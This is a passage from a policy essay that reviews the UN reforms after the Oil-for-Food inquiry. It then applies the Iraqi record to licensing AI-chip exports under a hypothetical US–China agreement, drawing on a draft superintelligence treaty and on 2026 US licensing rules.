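A company's risk of prosecution therefore depended heavily on its home country. Russia had no interest in pursuing its own.

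### Which reforms did the UN adopt?

Volcker argued that secretaries-general were chosen for their diplomatic skills and needed someone else to manage the organisation. The inquiry proposed a chief operating officer whom the General Assembly would appoint on the Security Council's recommendation. This would have given the officer some independence from the Secretary-General, but also given the Council's permanent members a say in another senior appointment. Member states did not create the post.

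| Proposal or problem | What the UN did | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| Chief operating officer | Nothing | The Secretary-General still appoints the deputy |
| Independent board responsible for all audits and investigations | Created an Independent Audit Advisory Committee, which began work in 2008 | Still exists, but only advises |
| Wider financial disclosure | Extended it in 2006 to more senior staff and those handling procurement or investments | Still in force |
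| Limits on jobs after leaving the UN | Introduced them in 2006 for procurement staff | Still in force |
| No protection for whistle-blowers | Adopted a protection policy in 2005 and opened an Ethics Office in 2006 | Both remain; the UN revised the policy in 2017 |
| Common accounting standards for UN agencies | Approved international standards in 2006 | In use across the UN system |
| Clear delegation of work by the Security Council | No general rule | Sanctions committees still normally decide by consensus |

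World leaders meeting at the UN in September 2005 had called for stronger oversight and an ethics office, so the inquiry was not the only reason for these changes. A temporary task force investigated procurement fraud from 2006, but the UN let it lapse at the end of 2008.

The advisory committee was the weakest substitute. The inquiry had called for a board directly responsible for auditors and investigators, because Sevan had been able to deny them the money and staff to examine his own office. An advisory committee can report such a conflict to the General Assembly but cannot settle it.

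The UN's rules on later employment also had a gap. About six months after resigning as humanitarian coordinator in Iraq, Hans von Sponeck agreed to introduce a German company to Iraqi officials who influenced Programme contracts, and the company paid him for it. This broke no UN rule, and restrictions limited to procurement staff would probably not have stopped him, because Iraq's ministries, not the UN, awarded those contracts.

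### Was the inquiry too lenient?

Two of the inquiry's investigators, Robert Parton and Miranda Duncan, resigned in April 2005, reportedly because they thought it had been too soft on Annan over Cotecna. Annan had described the inquiry's findings as an exoneration, but Pieth publicly rejected that description.

The most damaging document, a 1998 memo by the Cotecna executive Michael Wilson, surfaced later. It described "brief discussions" with the Secretary-General and his entourage about the company's bid. Wilson later disowned the account, and no other witness confirmed it. The inquiry was right not to treat the memo as proof that Annan knew of the bid. But several Cotecna witnesses had been evasive, and the inquiry could not force them to testify, so the lack of proof did not clear him. The inquiry severely criticised his management of the Programme, but he remained in office until his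 term ended in December 2006.

The criticism is stronger when applied to the Security Council. Annan asked the inquiry to investigate UN officials, agents and contractors, but his terms of reference did not mention the conduct of member states. The inquiry still described in detail how Council members had blocked action on surcharges and kickbacks. According to the United Nations, Volcker told member states that the UN should perhaps stay out of such programmes if the Council could not "make up its mind" and delegate. But the inquiry's four main recommendations did not include a change to the consensus rule that had let one government block a response to fraud.

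The focus on kickbacks also drew attention away from smuggling, which earned Iraq far more. According to the Independent Inquiry Committee, Iraq took in $10.2 billion illicitly during the Programme, of which $8.4 billion came from smuggling. Most of that trade took place under protocols with neighbouring governments, and the 661 Committee had formally "taken note" of Jordan's oil imports in 1991. American administrations knew about the Jordanian and Turkish trade and waived the penalties that US law would have imposed on aid to both countries.

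The inquiry devoted a long chapter of its September 2005 report to smuggling. But its October report, which named the companies, covered only the $1.8 billion that Iraq had taken through the Programme, and that figure dominated the headlines. Prosecutors could then pursue companies for kickbacks, but no court had jurisdiction over the Council members that had tolerated the larger smuggling trade.

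## What does the Iraqi record teach about licensing exports of AI chips under an international agreement?

The Iraqi record suggests that an agreement could track licensed AI chips closely and still fail to limit how many chips a country had, because inspecting licensed goods reveals almost nothing about goods that arrive by other routes. The record also supports deadlines for decisions, checks on chips while they are running, and a clear duty to act on warnings. It is a weaker guide to how the parties would behave, because Iraq was a defeated country under an embargo, while the main parties to a chip agreement would be the United States and China.

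AI chips are specialised processors that companies use in large numbers to train and run advanced AI models. An agreement to license their export is still hypothetical, although the American and Chinese presidents discussed AI three times in 2026. In Beijing in May they signed nothing on AI, and the US trade representative said chip export controls had not come up (Stan, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, 2026). In September they agreed to create a channel for AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). In Shenzhen in November they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to the US Treasury secretary (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Their disputes over chips and export controls remained open (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness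 in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026), and they published no agreed text on chips.

What does exist is a detailed draft of such an agreement, and an American licensing system for chips sold to China.

### Why an agreement might permit exports

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full treaty, with commentary, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that regards AI much smarter than humans as a threat to human survival. Their treaty would stop anyone from building such AI, possibly for decades, mainly by limiting training, the computing that creates or changes a model. They concede that the political will for it does not exist.

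The draft would still let member countries make, buy and run chips, because existing AI services are useful and don't need large new training runs, and because access to chips would reward countries for joining. Scher and colleagues considered banning chip production or destroying existing chips. Either step would lengthen the time a cheating country needed to build dangerous AI, but everyone would lose the benefits of permitted uses.

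The draft measures computing power in H100s, after a widely used chip from the American company Nvidia. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training with more than 10²⁴ operations | Prohibited |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Running a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s | Allowed only in a declared, monitored facility |
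| Selling chips to another member country | Presumption of approval |
| Selling chip-making equipment to another member country | Consensus of the governing council |
| Selling either to a non-member | Presumption of refusal |

A country that wanted to ship chips would notify the treaty's technical body at least 14 days ahead and wait for approval. Inspectors could watch the transfer, and the two countries would agree on the route, custody and receipt with the technical body. Each country would keep a register of its larger clusters and update it every 90 days. The register would list the location, type and quantity of the chips, and their serial numbers where available. A broken chip would count as working until the technical body had certified its destruction.

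Tracking would begin in the factory and continue after installation. Inspectors could use cameras, measure power consumption, or rerun some of the declared work to see whether the result matched. If they could not determine what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) concentrates on this last stage and sets out six layers of checks. Some rely on mechanisms in the chip, some on equipment outside it, such as taps on a data centre's network, and the rest on people, including whistleblowers. Several independent layers would improve on the Oil-for-Food Programme, in which a supplier's payment depended on one inspection at the border.

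### How the United States licenses chips for China

Until January 2026 the United States presumed that it would refuse licences to sell advanced AI chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for chips below two limits. One limit is on memory bandwidth, and the other is a score of 21,000 for "total processing performance", which combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H200 is below both. Jeffrey Kessler, the bureau's head, said that selling it to China "under controlled conditions" would strengthen the American technology industry.

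The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay orders from American customers, and that total shipments of the model to China and Macau will not exceed half of those to customers in the United States. A laboratory headquartered in the United States must test each shipment there, though it may test only a sample of the chips. The buyer must screen customers who will use the chips remotely, and the exporter must list remote users from China, Russia and six other places.

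In November the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) disclosed that the American government had approved the sale of more than 879,000 AI chips to China, about a quarter of the 3.4 million requested. CNA's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reported that these figures covered six months. Some approved buyers, including Alibaba and Tencent, were on the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged links to the Chinese military.

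China then held up many of the chips itself. By August it was licensing imports case by case, and each company had to keep most of its American allowance outside the mainland, as James reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026). In November around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, then stopped shipping them without explaining why.

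These figures are hard to reconcile. At roughly $31,000 each, the 2025 price of an H100, $2.4 billion would buy about 77,000 chips, and the stock in Hong Kong would be worth nearly $19 billion. H200s may sell at a different price, and Nvidia may not yet have booked the stored chips as sales. But an outsider estimating how many licensed chips China had would reach very different totals depending on whether they used approvals, sales or deliveries.

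The Bureau's other recent rule concerns chips that Chinese companies use without importing them, by renting computing power from data centres in other countries. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as a way to stop such arrangements from circumventing the controls on shipments. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, exporters have needed a licence since 19 November if they know that a data centre will provide companies from China and certain other countries with more than 12 million units of total processing performance. An H100 scores 15,824, so the threshold is equivalent to about 758 H100s, 47 times the size of the largest cluster that the draft treaty would leave unmonitored.

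The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might divert them. The public evidence of diversion is less specific than this requirement might suggest. The House Foreign Affairs Committee alleged that Nvidia had asked to rely on "possible chip-smuggling fronts" for some of its Chinese sales. This was a suspicion about intermediaries, and the committee's announcement did not include an estimate of how many chips had been smuggled.

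### Lists and thresholds

A chip agreement would probably gain from a published list like the Goods Review List of 2002. A seller could check a chip against a published limit before signing a contract, and a government that wanted to refuse a permitted model would have to argue for a new limit. The American system has only part of this benefit, because a chip below its published limits still needs a licence, which the government can refuse.

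The Iraqi list set thresholds for single items, so Iraq could have ordered unlimited growth medium in small packages. Limits on single chips would have the same weakness, because chips' power comes from combining them. To address this, the draft treaty counts chips together if they share a site or a fast network, and the American November rule adds up linked data centres. Someone still has to discover the links, though, and an owner who wanted to hide them would describe the sites as separate.

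In December 2002 the Security Council began limiting Iraq's imports of some goods according to estimated civilian need. The nearest American equivalent caps chip shipments to China at half of shipments to American customers, but that cap rises as American customers buy more and is not based on what Chinese civilians need. An agreement meant to limit a country's capacity would need a ceiling on the total.

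Chip thresholds would also become outdated much faster than limits on pumps or centrifuges. A single H100 would score roughly 490 million under the Goods Review List's formula, more than 17,000 times the limit for a computer in 2002. Scher and colleagues also cite an estimate that better software cuts the computing needed to train a model of a given ability by a factor of three each year. A limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to about five after one year and fewer than two after two years to provide the same protection, and by then it would cover some individuals' computers. They therefore want to restrict research into better methods as well. They would also let the head of the technical body change thresholds immediately in an emergency, but the governing council would have to agree for a change to last beyond thirty days.

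The case for a published list applies well to AI chips, because arbitrary refusals cause trouble in any licensing system. The Iraqi record provides almost no evidence on how to keep such a list up to date, since the Goods Review List was in force for only a year.

### Vetoes and deadlines

In some respects the draft treaty resembles the 661 Committee before 2002, when holds had no deadline. Its governing council would begin with two members, the United States and China, and each could veto decisions of the technical body that approves transfers. Sales between members would have a presumption of approval, but the article on transfers sets no deadline for the technical body to answer. Either power could therefore delay a shipment to a third country for commercial or diplomatic reasons, much as American officials delayed Chinese and Russian contracts while seeking votes.

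A veto can also protect a violator. All fifteen members of the 661 Committee had to agree before it could respond to kickbacks, and it never responded. The treaty's council would need consensus for every "proactive" decision, and its tasks include approving challenge inspections, which let inspectors visit a suspicious site. If such an approval counts as a proactive decision, the United States or China could block an inspection on its own territory. Scher and colleagues would let each power gather intelligence independently, which would help it discover cheating but would not give inspectors access to the site.

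These lessons are among the better supported, because the deadlocks came from the voting rules and would probably recur under similar ones. The 2002 remedy, automatic approval after a missed deadline, needs some adjustment. It was tolerable for a control unit in a power station, but under a chip agreement it could release 50,000 chips. An order of identical chips is easy to split, so the technical body could instead approve part of it when the deadline passed and send the rest to senior officials with a second deadline.

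Haste is a danger as well as delay. The Bureau expected its January rule to add about 100 licence applications a year, far fewer than the thousands of contracts that overwhelmed the UN's customs experts, although one application can cover a great many chips. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three unnamed people who said Kessler pressed the Bureau's staff to speed up H200 licences. President Trump had promised the sales after a summit with Xi, and Nvidia's chief executive had lobbied for them for months. This doesn't prove that the reviews were poor, but Iraq's contracts also moved faster when a government wanted something in return.

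### Checking chips after delivery

Inspectors at Iraq's borders confirmed that trucks had arrived, and civilian ministries then passed them to the army. The laboratory test in the January rule has a similar limitation. It can show that an H200 is no more powerful than the exporter claimed, but it takes place before the chip leaves the United States. After that, the conditions rely heavily on the buyer's own security and customer screening. The Bureau says it will routinely verify exporters' certifications by whatever methods it considers appropriate, but its summary of the conditions includes no schedule of visits to data centres.

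Chips are easier to misuse than trucks in one respect, because nobody has to move them. An operator can use the same chips to answer customers' questions in the afternoon and train a prohibited model overnight, or to serve a forbidden customer on another continent. The November rule covers such changes of use after export, even if the current owner took no part in the original sale. But it applies only when the exporter or a later seller knows about the use, so its effect depends largely on whether that company has a reason to find out.

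Occasional inspections would not be enough. Iraqi ministries borrowed trucks back from the army when UN observers wanted to see them, and a data centre could stop a forbidden job even more quickly. The draft treaty therefore calls for continuous on-site monitoring. Some of its methods would limit what chips can do as well as record it. With 2025 techniques, for example, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so slow cables would hinder training but still allow finished models to run.

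Automatic location checks might eventually reduce the need for inspectors. But Scher and colleagues think owners could probably get around the existing technology, for instance by not updating a chip's software. They expect that developing mechanisms that could withstand a capable government will take another two to five years, and installing them would take longer. Until then, inspectors would have to know where the chips were and have physical access to them.

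The inference from trucks to chips is strong because a check on arrival cannot detect a later change in how either is used. The Iraqi record does not show whether continuous monitoring would work, because the Programme never tried it on equipment of this kind.

### Who pays the inspector?

The Programme depended on private firms whose interests sometimes conflicted with their duties, as when Saybolt's oil inspector was bribed. The January rule has better safeguards against such conflicts. A testing laboratory may have no financial interest in any party to the sale, and no company from China or the other listed countries may control it. Its work is also easy to verify because a second laboratory can retest a chip, whereas nobody could remeasure a tanker's cargo after it had been unloaded and refined.

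The buyer's duty to screen its own customers is the weaker point. A data centre earns money from the customers it is supposed to turn away, just as BNP earned fees from oil traders who wanted to remain anonymous while it held the UN's account. This suggests that someone other than the data centre should see the customer list and have a duty to question it. The January rule partly does this by requiring the exporter to submit a list of remote users with the application, but customers can change after the licence is granted, and a customer can be a front for someone else.

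### Prices, owners and payments

Iraq's kickbacks showed in the prices of goods, and its oil surcharges showed in the choice of obscure buyers. Officials noticed both, but nobody had a clear duty to act. For chips, the buyer's ownership would be a more useful warning sign than price. A new trading company that orders thousands of chips but has no data centre or electricity supply deserves the same suspicion as the obscure oil buyers did. If the House committee's description of Nvidia's intermediaries is accurate, reviewers are already seeing such companies in applications.

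Prices would be less informative for AI chips than they were for Iraq's contracts. A Chinese technology company spends its own money, so unlike Iraq it has no reason to want inflated prices. A high price could still be a warning sign, because a buyer who cannot get a licence may pay a reseller extra, and standard chips from a few makers are easier to price than equipment built specially for Iraq. But this premium would mostly appear in sales that no licensing officer sees. The useful lesson is that an agreement should specify who investigates a suspicious owner or price, and should let that person stop the shipment during the investigation.

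The escrow account is the part of the Programme least applicable to AI chips. It worked because the embargo made the UN account the only legal destination for Iraq's oil money. Neither the United States nor China would let an international body hold its companies' revenue. An agreement could use a more modest version, with a bank holding back the last part of the price until inspectors found the chips' serial numbers in the declared data centre. This would give the seller a reason to care where the chips went, but the seller would also bear the cost if the buyer's government delayed the inspection, or refused the import as Beijing did in 2026.

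TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and the United States now charges a 25 percent tariff on eligible chips that enter the US on their way to China. The US government therefore collects revenue from sales it is supposed to judge on security grounds. The Iraqi program had no close parallel, although the UN also funded its administration of the program from a fixed share of the oil sales it supervised.

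### The chips nobody licensed

Iraq got 82 percent of its illicit income from smuggling and trade agreements outside the Programme, and the Polish missile engines never came before the 661 Committee. An invented example shows why even perfect control of licensed chips would similarly miss chips traded outside the licensing system.

Suppose a country imports 100,000 chips under licence. Inspectors find every one, match its serial number to the register, and confirm that it does only permitted work. The country may still have other chips that it bought through front companies, made itself, or acquired before the agreement.

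| Unlicensed chips | Total chips | Licensed share of the total | What inspectors find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 100% | All 100,000 licensed chips, used as permitted |
| 20,000 | 120,000 | 83% | All 100,000 licensed chips, used as permitted |
| 200,000 | 300,000 | 33% | All 100,000 licensed chips, used as permitted |

The total includes both licensed and unlicensed chips, but the inspection establishes only the number of licensed ones. A perfect result is equally likely in all three rows, so it gives no reason to believe one row over another. Checking the licensed chips more often or more thoroughly would not change this. A country with a secret data centre would have good reason to keep its declared ones in perfect order, so following the rules for licensed chips is not good evidence that a country is honest about the rest.

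To put an upper limit on the unknown number, inspectors need information from outside the licensed channel, ideally from the factories. If the world's chip makers report producing one million chips and inspectors find 970,000 worldwide, at most 30,000 are missing, provided that the production records are complete and no unmonitored factory exists. UN weapons inspectors used a supplier's sales figures in much the same way to expose Iraq's biological programme.

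Even a good count would leave room for cheating. A one percent error in the million is 10,000 chips. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need about two years to carry out 10²⁴ operations, the level at which their treaty prohibits training. At the same efficiency, 10,000 H100s would need about 28 hours. Real clusters of that size lose some efficiency, but they would still finish within days. The danger therefore depends on the absolute number of hidden chips, as Scher and colleagues argue, and an agreement that tracked 99 percent of the world's supply could still miss enough to train a prohibited model.

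Hidden chips need electricity and buildings, which gives intelligence agencies another way to look for them. Scher and colleagues think a site with 100,000 chips would be easy to find and one with 10,000 probably fairly easy. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. A government could split its secret stock among many small sites, but it would then have to train models over slower connections between them. It could also hide a cluster in a military data centre.

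Under any agreement, records of licensed chips would not show how many unlicensed ones exist. The 82 percent figure cannot be used to estimate what share of AI chips smugglers might handle, because it measures income, most of it from oil that Iraq sold to neighbours while Council members ignored the sales. The neighbours' behaviour is more relevant. Iraq's smuggling lasted because countries on the route profited from it, and a chip agreement would likewise depend on the conduct of countries where distributors and data centres do business.

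### How far the comparison holds

AI chips would be easier to track than most of the goods Iraq bought, because far fewer companies make them. Thousands of companies can make a pump or a truck, but Nvidia designs the great majority of AI chips, and TSMC manufactures around 90 percent of the most advanced processors. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest patterns. Inspectors could therefore follow a chip from its manufacture and record its serial number before it reached a trader.

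This advantage is greatest for new chips from monitored factories. Chips sold before the agreement may have passed through several owners, and the draft treaty would give countries 120 days to find and register their larger clusters. China is also developing its own supply chain. Scher and colleagues think monitoring would still be feasible, but it would require the United States to trust inspections of Chinese factories and China to trust inspections of American data centres.

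A larger difference between the two cases is the power of the parties. The Council could impose inspections on Iraq because Iraq had lost a war, and could continue the sanctions without Iraq's consent. The United States and China could each leave a chip agreement, veto its decisions, and build much of what they could not buy. Neither would accept the kind of bombing that destroyed Iraq's factories as a normal means of enforcement.

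One could therefore object that a coercive system is a poor guide to a negotiated one. Iraq never wanted the controls and gained from every failure, while countries that sign an agreement presumably want it to succeed. On this view, treaties between equals are better models. Scher and colleagues draw mainly on such treaties, in nuclear and chemical arms control. The objection is right about motives. Iraq's persistence in cheating is weak evidence of how hard China or the United States would try to cheat, and the escrow account could hardly have existed without coercion.

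But many of the Programme's failures came from the governments and companies that were supposed to enforce it. American officials put contracts on hold without giving good reasons, Russia blocked action on surcharges, and banks and inspectors had conflicts of interest. Those problems did not depend on Iraq's defeat, and they might be worse in an agreement between equals, because the countries under inspection would sit on the governing council.

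Iraq also negotiated some of the Programme's terms. It kept the right to choose its trading partners and used that right to collect illegal payments. A concession in the draft treaty could become a similar weakness. To make the agreement acceptable, the treaty would give foreign inspectors less physical access to data centres that are sensitive for national security, where a government would be most likely to hide prohibited work.

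Whether any of this would succeed still depends on countries' motives. The controls on Iraq worked best while Saddam Hussein hoped to have the sanctions lifted, and Scher and colleagues expect access to chips to give other countries a similar reason to comply. China's conduct in 2026 suggests that this incentive is limited. Beijing restricted imports of chips that Washington had already approved, because it wanted to depend less on American technology. China might value the freedom to make its own chips more than access to imported ones, and it might value even more an assurance that the United States was not secretly training a more powerful model.
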